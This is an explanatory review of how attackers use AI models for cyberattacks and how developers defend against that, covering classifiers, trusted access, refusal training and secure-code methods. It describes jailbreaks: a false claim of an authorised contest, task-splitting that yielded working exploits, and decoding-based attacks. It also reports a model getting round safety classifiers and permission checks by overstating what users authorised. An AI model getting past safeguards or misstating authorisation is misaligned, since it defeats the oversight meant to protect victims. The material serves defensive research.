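The evidence is most consistent on speed. IBM X-Force, IBM's threat research group, called the AI-generated malware Slopoly "relatively unspectacular" but said that AI lets attackers develop such malware in a fraction of the time it used to take. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a case from Google's research in which attackers broke into a cloud system, then used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials, all in under six hours. In November 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that one framework had exploited known flaws with no human input. Software makers had already released fixes, so the attack depended on victims who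 hadn't installed them. None of these accounts compares the attack with a similar one without AI, so they don't show how much time AI saved.

AI helps skilled attackers more than it helps novices. Talos found that unskilled users could produce tools that technically worked, but had trouble fixing or extending them. Skilled users built effective attack platforms and automated the search for new vulnerabilities. One experienced bulk-mail operator with limited programming ability had a model build and run a whole mailing system. The system's email authentication was broken for the entire recorded period, and the model spent much of its time repairing faults its earlier changes had caused.

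In May 2026, Google reported the first case it had identified of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI assistance. A zero-day exploit is code that attacks a flaw before a fix exists. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a wide scale, and Google says it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

Some AI-assisted attacks have clearly succeeded:

- **Exposed files.** Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes an operator who built a scanner with Codex and Claude Code, after telling Codex that the work was for an authorised contest. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026, the operation collected 2,975 working keys and credentials from 1,742 hosts. The scanner looked for sensitive files that people had left accessible online, so these thefts required little technical skill.
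- **A known flaw in web software.** A French-speaking attacker used AI to turn public research on a flaw called React2Shell into an automated system for stealing credentials. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that it scanned 9,180 hosts and took credentials and source code from 54. Talos rated the attacker a novice-to-intermediate programmer and found that some of the code didn't work as advertised.

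The 54 hosts are 0.6% of those scanned, but this rate is a poor measure of the code's quality because many of the other hosts may not have had the flaw. Even a very low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily scan thousands of hosts.

Both tools scanned from the attackers' side, so Unit 42 would probably not have found them on its customers' endpoints. This helps explain how Unit 42's low count can be correct even though Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". Google's team drew on investigations of break-ins and on activity in Gemini, which can show how attackers work even when they leave no unusual file behind.

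Google's evidence has its own biases. Google sells both security services and Gemini, so it benefits when customers take the threat seriously and when its safeguards look effective. It can see misuse of Gemini directly, but not what people do with models they run on their own computers. Every other source here also depends on someone noticing an attack or making a mistake, so the most successful attackers are the least likely to be recorded.

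## How do developers stop a model from answering malicious requests?

Developers check who is asking, screen the request, train the model to refuse, examine the answer while the model writes it, and look for misuse afterwards. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, with no outside filters, refused 90.3% of malicious requests made through its coding agent. Filters can catch many of the rest, but they also block some legitimate security work. Most of these defences depend on the developer running the model, so they don't apply when people download a model and run it themselves.

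### Code that attackers and defenders both need

A security team may need a program that attacks a flaw to test whether a fix works. An attacker wants the same program and may ask for it in the same words. Young and Moody warn that models could harm teaching, research and defence if they refuse to explain security techniques as well as to write malware.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories for the classifiers around Fable 5:

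| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing or debugging malware, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Block, until there are better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
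| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, with some blocks in error |

Anthropic blocks some techniques that defenders also use regularly, because it judges that they help attackers far more than defenders. Whether a high-risk request is legitimate depends on who is doing the work and whether they have permission, and the text of the request can't prove either.

Where to draw the line also depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new.

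Anthropic has already loosened its restrictions once. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks searches of compiled programs, because Anthropic considers those more typical of attackers, who often lack the source code. The block also affects some defenders who lack it.

### Checking who is asking

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised test attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive rather than more skilled.

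In OpenAI's examples, the default model declines to write an exploit for a published flaw and instead offers a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. The model for verified defenders provides the exploit and a practice server to run it on, but declines when the user then asks to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool and tests it on the practice server.

Vetting checks the user but not every target. In the published example, the user supplies a web address and no proof of owning it. An approved user could also abuse their access, or someone could steal their account. OpenAI therefore requires phishing-resistant logins for its most permissive models and still blocks malware deployment and theft of login details at every access level. The main drawback is that some honest people have trouble getting approval, probably including students and independent researchers.

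Vetting an organisation gives better evidence of authorisation than a claim typed into a chat. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Organisations can now apply for access to the newest Mythos model through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

Providers know much less about their ordinary users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

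### Screening the request

A prompt classifier reads a request before the model answers it. When Fable 5's safeguards hand a flagged request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, the user sees a message about the switch, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*

Every classifier has to balance missing attacks against wrongly blocking users. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches mostly harmless material.

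It is hard to tell from the published figures how often this affects honest users. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 fell back to the older model in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption, not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, many of whom never ask about security, so a professional defender could be blocked far more often.

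The safeguards can also hurt performance on other work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares Anthropic's scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards intervened on tasks that paddo describes as unrelated to cybersecurity.

Blocking a known attack technique can make false alarms more common. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to this known technique, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier will block new ones.

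Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The classifier keeps users from using the stronger model's extra ability, but they may still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

A request can also look harmless because it is only one part of a malicious task. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to reproduce attacks on known flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers got answers by splitting the work into parts that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, each with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone, but it doesn't report testing this.

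### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training changes the model itself, so it works even when no classifier flags the request. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request. For a malicious request, the preferred answer is usually a refusal and the other is harmful code.

Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, give the formula. Write *x* for the request, *y*⁺ for the preferred answer and *y*⁻ for the other. Each answer *y* has a score:

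$$s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability from the model in training, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original. The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a given change counts. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss:

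$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\big(s(x,y^+)-s(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb E$ means the average over all pairs, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. At the start of training, both scores are zero, so $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful code, $\sigma$ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

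Anthropic measured how often its models refuse requests in Claude Code by running 61 malicious and 61 permitted prompts ten times each, without its extra production filters. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones, which included scanning networks and testing websites for vulnerabilities. Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests (83.6%) but helped with more permitted ones (99.7%). Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% and helped with 96.9%. With so few prompts, the difference between the refusal rates of Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5 means little.

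These models rarely refused permitted work. The older models that Campbell and colleagues tested on requests from a cyber defence competition did so more often. The two sets of prompts come from different sources, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, but Xu and colleagues note that it is expensive up front because developers have to train each model separately on carefully chosen data. The trained model can consider the whole conversation, but it can also fail to keep to its earlier judgement. In long conversations, Anthropic's reviewers saw Mythos 5.1 sometimes relax a limit it had already set.

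Developers can make up for some of this by putting safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model. Across harmful requests of all kinds, 94.67% of the same model's responses were harmless without a system prompt, compared with 99.53% on claude.ai, which has one. The share of harmless requests it refused rose from 0% to 0.34%.

### CodeShield: a safe answer in code

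A model that has learned to refuse only in prose can fail to refuse when software restricts its output to code, for example through constrained decoding. To address this, Zhang and colleagues' CodeShield also teaches the model to respond with harmless code unrelated to the request. It trains the model to prefer a refusal first, harmless code second, and harmful code last.

CodeShield keeps the DPO loss but changes the pairs of answers used in training. For each of 2,000 malicious prompts, Zhang and colleagues drew five unrelated snippets from a public collection of code. They ranked each snippet below a refusal in one pair and above harmful code in another, which produced 20,000 pairs. They varied the snippets because a model that always gave the same harmless code would be easier to manipulate. The researchers also trained the models on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve their programming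 ability.

The table compares the original models with versions trained in two ways. "Refusal only" uses the same malicious prompts as the other method, but without harmless code as a preferred answer. The first two columns of results give the attack success rate, averaged over requests from RMCBench and MalwareBench. The last column gives the average pass@1 on two sets of ordinary programming tasks.

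| Model and training | Attacks, prose allowed | Attacks, code only | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, original | 28.36% | 83.11% | 68.60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, refusal only | 5.41% | 77.39% | 65.43% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeShield | 2.08% | 5.57% | 66.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 71.88% | 84.28% | 49.29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal only | 34.33% | 45.53% | 44.93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CodeShield | 22.60% | 5.61% | 51.53% |
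| Llama 3 8B, original | 54.46% | 66.74% | 53.70% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal only | 9.52% | 46.64% | 45.15% |
| Llama 3 8B, CodeShield | 4.82% | 7.87% | 46.92% |

CodeShield reduced harmful output on all three models, especially when they could write only code. It also resisted attacks fairly well when another model spent up to ten rounds trying to get around it, with attack success rates between 4.39% and 12.64%. But Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers to 22.60% of requests when it could write prose, so teaching it a safe response in code didn't fully fix its ordinary refusals.

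The effect on ordinary coding varied by model. Zhang and colleagues call it acceptable, though Llama 3 lost almost seven percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B improved, probably because of the extra training on code. CodeShield did better than refusal-only training on all three models, so the harmless code doesn't seem to have caused the losses.

A false alarm could be especially confusing with CodeShield, because a model that can write only code might answer a legitimate request with an unrelated program and no explanation. The ordinary programming tasks don't test for such false alarms, because they aren't requests for security work. All three models are also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

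### PurpCode: reasoning about the rules

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. The method covers malicious requests and insecure code, and has two stages.

In the first stage, rule learning, the researchers give the model a request, safety guidelines and hints about the relevant weaknesses. The model writes eight responses, each with an analysis and an answer. If the request is to load a settings file, for example, the analysis should mention that one loading function is unsafe and name the safe alternative. Automatic checks look for insecure code, harmful help, failed tests and unnecessary refusals, and the researchers train the model on a response that passes.

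The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on many more tasks and the same kinds of check score its answers. Training compares each answer's reward *r* with the others for the same request:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{d}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward for that request, and $d$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

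With a simple security reward, the model learned that writing no code always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues therefore gave secure code a reward of 1, a refusal without code 0.8, and insecure code 0. If three answers to a request are secure and the fourth is a refusal, the refusal scores below the average of 0.95, so training discourages it. If the other three are insecure, the refusal scores above the average of 0.2, so training encourages it.

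The table compares PurpCode with SafeCoder, the earlier training method, on the same 14-billion-parameter model. University teams wrote the attacks in the first row to defeat an 8-billion-parameter version of PurpCode.

| Test | Original | SafeCoder | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code under attack by university teams | 47.9% | 67.9% | 79.3% |
| Safe answers to requests for help with cyberattacks | 99.1% | 99.5% | 96.2% |
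| Appropriate answers to harmless requests that resemble attacks | 90.1% | 26.3% | 97.9% |
| Working and secure Python programs | 48.0% | 20.0% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary programming tasks (HumanEval+) | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.4% |

PurpCode's best result is on harmless requests. It improved security while reducing unnecessary refusals, whereas SafeCoder made the model safer partly by making it much less useful. PurpCode did slightly worse than the original model on direct requests for help with cyberattacks, a difference Liu and colleagues attribute to chance. It also lost about two points on MBPP+, another set of ordinary programming tasks.

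The gains in security need more caution. Amazon's CodeGuru, the scanner used for the first row, also supplied rewards during training. On CodeLMSec, which uses a different scanner, the secure share rose from 39.6% to 98.4%, so the model didn't just learn to pass CodeGuru's checks. But on the test that checked whether programs were both working and secure, the share that were both rose by only four percentage points. Every score on that test is a multiple of 4%, so the gain probably came from a single task.

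PurpCode is also weaker when an attack spans several messages. A 32-billion-parameter version resisted 87.8% of one kind of multi-turn attack, compared with 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because their reinforcement learning used only single messages.

### Reading the answer as it appears

An output classifier checks the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through. Disguised requests are less of a problem here, because the harmful code itself has to appear in the answer. But the code may still look harmless out of context, like a script that encrypts every file in a folder. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore uses a classifier that evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

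Running a large classifier on every exchange would take a lot of computation, so the system works in two stages. First, a linear probe does a simple calculation on values the model already computes as it writes. United Nations University reports that the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. A separate classifier then examines the flagged exchanges, and the final decision gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The paper reports that this design needs 40 times less computation than its baseline classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

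The system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. Even a rate that low adds up in long sessions. If a classifier had an independent 0.05% chance of wrongly blocking each exchange, a session with 100 exchanges would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrong block.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the protected model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. This is strong evidence against a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests. It doesn't rule out narrower jailbreaks, since an attack that worked on seven of the eight questions would not count as a success.

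Anthropic uses a similar two-stage design for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, but with a wider safety margin, so the 0.05% rate doesn't apply to it. To test the safeguards, an automated attacker gets up to 400 attempts at a task and can return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever it is blocked. SC Media reports that the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and had not seen successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 on a revised set of tasks.

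A different automated attacker, from the testing company Gray Swan, asked Fable 5.1 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information for only two questions, both dual-use.

Running a probe requires white-box access to the model, so companies that build on someone else's model usually can't use one. They can still check the text with their own classifier.

### Looking for misuse afterwards

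Monitoring examines past activity, so it can find patterns that no single request reveals. It is the defense most likely to catch someone who splits a project between conversations on the same account. An attacker who spreads the work over several accounts or providers is harder to spot. Monitoring also usually comes too late to stop the first piece of malware, although the provider can close the account and train its classifiers on what it finds.

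The main drawback is reduced privacy. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or future models that are at least as capable, partly to deal with malicious activity.

Monitoring can also reveal problems with the other defences. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

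### Models that anyone can download

People who run a downloaded model don't need an account with its developer, and the developer can't see their requests. These users can leave out the classifiers that check prompts and outputs, write their own system prompt, and choose how the software picks each token. A company that hosts the model for others can add these protections back, but only for its own customers.

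Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so it stays in place even when nobody runs a separate filter. This is the main argument for methods such as CodeShield and PurpCode. But people who have the weights can train the model further, and Zhang and colleagues cite research in which training on harmful examples weakened a model's refusals. They tested CodeShield against people who control the prompt and restrict the output, but not against people who retrain the model.

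## Can security rules be enforced while each token is chosen?

Security rules can be enforced while each token is chosen, but only if software can check them on an unfinished program. For example, a decoder can stop a model from writing code that divides by a number that might be zero. Requiring a program to check the user's permission is harder, because the check might still come later in the code. Forbidding tokens can also lead a model to write programs that don't work, so some researchers make secure code more likely without forbidding any tokens.

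### Removing forbidden tokens

Constrained decoding changes how software picks tokens from a model's probabilities, without changing the model. Before each pick, a checker finds the tokens that can follow the code so far in at least one valid program. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Write $P(t)$ for the model's probability of token $t$ at some step, given the prompt and the code so far, and $V$ for the set of allowed tokens. The new probability is:

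$$Q(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{P(t)}{\sum_{u\in V}P(u)} & \text{if } t\in V\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a rule forbids A. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.5, so B's rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and C's to 0.4.

These odds don't reflect how likely each choice is to lead to a valid program. Suppose the model, without constraints, would finish a valid program one time in ten after B and nine times in ten after C. If you generated many programs, valid ones with B would make up 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 of the total, and valid ones with C 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If you then threw away the invalid programs, about 14% of the rest would have B and 86% would have C, whereas constrained decoding picks B 60% of the time.

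In general, the right probability is proportional to $P(t)\,h(t)$, where $h(t)$ is the chance that the model would finish a valid program after $t$. Constrained decoding treats every $h(t)$ above zero as if it were 1. Calculating $h(t)$ exactly requires considering every possible continuation of the program, which is rarely practical. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) acknowledges the distortion but notes that both commercial and open-source tools use constrained decoding because it is simple.

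The distortion matters most after a choice like B, when the checker has to block most of what the model would normally write and only low-probability continuations remain.

### From syntax to types

The simplest rules come from a language's grammar, which can require a closing bracket for every opening one. The usual grammars can't require a variable to exist before the code uses it, because that depends on the rest of the program.

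Biagiola and colleagues cite a finding that only about 6% of compilation errors in generated TypeScript are purely syntactic. The other 94% are type errors, such as passing text to a function that takes a number. Mündler and colleagues therefore built a decoder that checks types in unfinished TypeScript programs.

When Biagiola and colleagues re-tested this decoder, it produced fewer working programs than ordinary decoding. They tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on HumanEval, and the weakest and strongest of these on MBPP. Ordinary decoding did better at every setting except two, where the difference wasn't significant. At a temperature of 0.1 on HumanEval, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of tasks without constraints and 72.3% with them. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 35.7% and 32.0%.

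The main cause seems to be that the checker rejects valid TypeScript programs. It doesn't support imports, user-defined types or calls to functions that the program defines further down. It rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without constraints. In one task, the unconstrained model called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it later. With constraints, the checker blocked that name after `is`, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated the same text until it hit the time or token limit.

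One remedy is to train the model to write programs that the checker accepts. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's HumanEval score with constraints to about 77%, still below the 82% it reached without constraints. After training, Gemma-2-2B scored the same with and without constraints, but partly because its score without constraints fell.

A better remedy is a checker that accepts every valid program. Biagiola and colleagues tried this with TOML, a format for settings files that is simple enough for a checker to cover completely. Constrained decoding beat ordinary decoding by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they removed the checker's support for some TOML features, performance fell by as much as 97%. Constraints can therefore help, especially with weak models, but a rule that bans a legitimate feature can do more harm than the errors it prevents.

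### From types to safety rules

Many security flaws depend on the values a program handles, which ordinary types don't describe. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDecode*, extend constrained decoding to three such errors in the C language: using a null pointer (an address that points to nothing), dividing by zero, and reading a variable that has no value yet. Their example includes these two lines:

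```c
int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
*x = 16 / num;
```

The first line requests memory, which can fail and leave `x` null. The second line uses `x` and divides by `num` without checking either. Later code can't repair this, so the decoder has to block the second line until the program has ruled out a null `x` and a zero `num`.

AGDecode translates the grammar and the safety rules into logical formulas, with placeholders for the code that doesn't exist yet. It then uses a solver, a program that analyzes such formulas, to check whether any safe completion remains. Maghera and colleagues prove that the method blocks exactly the right tokens if the solver always gives an answer.

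In a test with CodeLlama-13B on 77 programming tasks, 22% to 25% of the solver queries reached the five-second time limit. Approving a token took a median of 1.1 to 2.0 seconds, depending on the temperature, while rejecting one usually took a few milliseconds at most. These figures imply roughly a minute or more of checking per task.

When a query times out, the decoder can reject the token, which is safe but may block good code. It can also accept the token, since a later query may still show whether the code is safe. The tested system accepted such tokens but could not undo them. If a later query found a fault, any of the unchecked tokens could have caused it.

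Checking was often faster at the end of a statement, because a half-written expression can still be completed in many ways. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking whole statements where checking every token is too slow. They show that removing a null check from one program makes the decoder block a later array access, but they don't report how many of the finished programs worked. Their rules also lack a full model of memory, so they can't guarantee memory safety in general.

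This method suits null pointers because a pointer has to be checked before it is used. Other security rules don't set a fixed order. Livshits points out that a partial program that hasn't yet cleaned up untrusted input isn't necessarily insecure, because it may do so later.

A designer can avoid this by attaching the rule to the dangerous operation. In the surname lookup, the decoder could require the first argument of `cursor.execute` to be fixed text. That would prevent the injection, but it would also block a harmless program that builds its query from a fixed list of column names. The TypeScript checker has the same fault. A missing permission check is even harder to prevent, because the decoder would need information about which actions require permission.

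Livshits proposes applying hard rules to diffusion models, where a draft of the whole program is available to check. Many security fixes change only a line or two, so the system might be able to correct one part of the draft without changing the rest. He argues for this but hasn't tested it.

### SVEN and CodeGuard+

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, the first well-known attempt to steer a code model towards security. SVEN trains one prefix for secure code and another for vulnerable code, each with about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. The chosen prefix is placed before the prompt and influences every later token, but it doesn't forbid any. SVEN raised the share of CodeGen-2.7B's programs that were secure from 59% to 92%.

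That share covered programs that could be parsed and compiled, whether or not they worked. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeGuard+, a benchmark that also tests whether the programs work. It has 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python, covering 34 CWE types. With one common sampling method, SVEN scored 71.91% on its original measure, but only 29.14% of its programs were both functional and secure, compared with about 26% for the unmodified model.

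Fu and colleagues instead proposed constrained decoding, with rules written by hand for each task. Later studies also call this method CodeGuard+. Each rule is a keyword or a short template, and the researchers say anyone who has taken an undergraduate security course could write them. Many of the rules require something to appear in the code, such as a check that an array index is within bounds. The main decoder keeps several partial programs at once and samples among them while enforcing the rules. With it, CodeGen-2.7B's functional-and-secure rate reached 51.25%, compared with 36.3% for SVEN using a better sampling method than before.

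All six open-weight models that used this decoder also beat GPT-4, which ran without constraints. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4 because the researchers had written the rules for the same 91 tasks, so the rules gave the smaller models a hint about each task.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, tested SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec and CodeGuard+'s decoder on two sets of more than 1,000 tasks each. They found that all these methods often reduced functionality to improve security, and that many made the model worse when security and functionality were measured together. Some outputs were secure because the risky lines had been removed or because the code was unrelated to the task. For example, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite originally wrote a working but vulnerable program for creating files, but with CodeGuard+'s decoder it wrote only the imports and the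 first line of the function.

Tessa and colleagues give similar examples from a task that involves checking a login token. SVEN's program stopped with an error, PromSec's program lacked the requested function, and SafeCoder's program had garbled words from the prompt in a function definition.

Dai and colleagues also found that CodeQL, the scanner used for many published security scores, can miss more than 20% of the weaknesses in generated code. But their leading example is debatable. The program runs a shell script without checking it for malicious commands, but the task was to run the supplied script.

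### Steering by internal values

Before a model produces token probabilities, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Steering changes these numbers. If researchers can find a direction that separates secure code from insecure code, they can shift the activations along it toward secure code.

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, look for this direction with pairs of programs that differ only in security. They show the model both versions, labelled A and B, and record its activations with each answer. The direction is the difference between the averages:

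$$v=\text{mean}(a_{\text{secure}})-\text{mean}(a_{\text{insecure}})$$

While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of this direction to the activations in one layer:

$$a\leftarrow a+\alpha v$$

For example, if the averages are (2, 5) for secure answers and (1, 7) for insecure ones, then *v* is (1, −2). With α set to 1, activations of (3, 6) become (4, 4). In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers instead of two. The later layers turn the altered numbers into token probabilities, so some tokens become more likely and others less likely, but none becomes impossible.

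About 50 pairs were enough to find a stable direction. It clearly separated secure from insecure answers in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and steering in early or late layers had almost no effect. A direction taken from Python examples also worked for other languages.

Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are often "aware" of flaws as they write them. A more cautious reading is that the model's activations contain information about security that doesn't always affect which token is most likely.

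The table gives the functional-and-secure rate for the two models on which they compared steering with the decoder from Fu and colleagues.

| Benchmark and model | Unchanged | Steering | Constrained decoding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGuard+, Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 52.9% | 59.2% | 61.6% |
| CodeGuard+, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 52.8% | 60.3% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| CWEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% | 16.8% | 15.9% | 17.4% |
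| CWEval, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 16.8% | 20.1% | 19.2% | 19.7% |

Constrained decoding did better than steering on the benchmark its rules were written for. On CWEval, steering was ahead by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Using both gave the highest score in three of the four rows, so the methods seem to fix partly different mistakes.

The gains varied widely by model. On CodeGuard+, steering added 7.5 percentage points for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite but only 0.9 for StarCoder2, too little to distinguish from chance. Steering toward insecure code should have lowered the score, but two of the six models scored slightly higher than they did without steering. The paper's comparison with SafeCoder on Mistral also seems to contain an error, because the figures for steered Mistral match those for unsteered CodeLlama in another table. With the correct row, steering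 and SafeCoder would be about equal on Mistral, at 48.7% and 49.0%.

### Mixture of Corrections

Adding the same direction at every token also changes code that was already fine. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) intervene only when they detect a risk. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, for each of nine CWE types.

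The probes were much more accurate than the model's own answers. When Yu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B whether pieces of code were vulnerable, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Probes on its activations were right 79% of the time.

Each weakness type *j* has its own correction, $\Delta_j$. If *R* is the set of types that the probes flag at the current token, the software changes the activations *s* as follows:

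$$s\leftarrow s+\alpha(t)\sum_{j\in R}\Delta_j$$

If no probe flags anything, the activations stay as they are. The factor $\alpha(t)$ shrinks as the number of new tokens *t* grows, because the effect of the corrections builds up over a long answer.

Yu and colleagues tried four ways to calculate the corrections. The simplest is the difference between averages, as in the method of Wendlinger and colleagues. Another follows the shortest path across the probe's boundary between secure and vulnerable code. A third finds that boundary in a compressed version of the activations, and the last uses a small neural network to calculate a correction suited to the current activations.

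On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of programs in which CodeQL found none of the main weaknesses rose from 76.8% to between 82.9% and 85.7%, depending on the type of correction. The 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions gained at most 1.2 percentage points.

Both safeguards helped. With corrections based on the probe's boundary, the 7-billion-parameter model passed 82.0% of HumanEval tasks with the shrinking factor and 69.6% without it, although its security score was slightly higher without it. When the software applied corrections even where no probe had flagged a risk, both the HumanEval and security scores fell.

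The paper's headline result is a gain of 8.9 points in security "while simultaneously improving functionality" by 2.1 points, but the two gains come from different types of correction. The type with the best security score improved functionality by 1.3 points. Yu and colleagues also measured security and functionality on separate tasks, so their results don't show how many programs were both functional and secure. Fu and colleagues had criticised the evaluation of SVEN for the same flaw.

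### Changing the scores or the weights

Other methods act later, on the scores that the model converts into token probabilities. Contrastive decoding compares two sets of scores for the next token, such as one that leans towards secure code and one that leans towards insecure code, and favours tokens that score better in the first set than in the second. SCoDE does this with a matrix trained to shift the scores at the model's output. A related method, CoSec, runs a small security-trained model alongside the main one and uses it to adjust the probabilities. DeepGuard guides decoding with extra modules that combine signals from several layers.

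All of these add work at every token. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, change the model's weights once and then use ordinary decoding. They train one copy of the model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives two task vectors, $\tau_{\text{sec}}$ and $\tau_{\text{insec}}$, which record how the training changed each weight. The new weights are:

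$$W=W_{\text{base}}+\tau_{\text{sec}}-1.5\,\tau_{\text{insec}}$$

Suppose a weight starts at 2.0, rises to 2.1 in the secure copy and falls to 1.9 in the vulnerable one. Its new value is 2.0 + 0.1 − 1.5 × (−0.1) = 2.25, which is further in the secure direction than the secure copy's 2.1.

This works only if the two copies change in different ways. With standard training, most weights moved in the same direction in both copies, probably because both were learning the same tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore used a method that focuses on the tokens that differ between the secure and vulnerable versions of a program.

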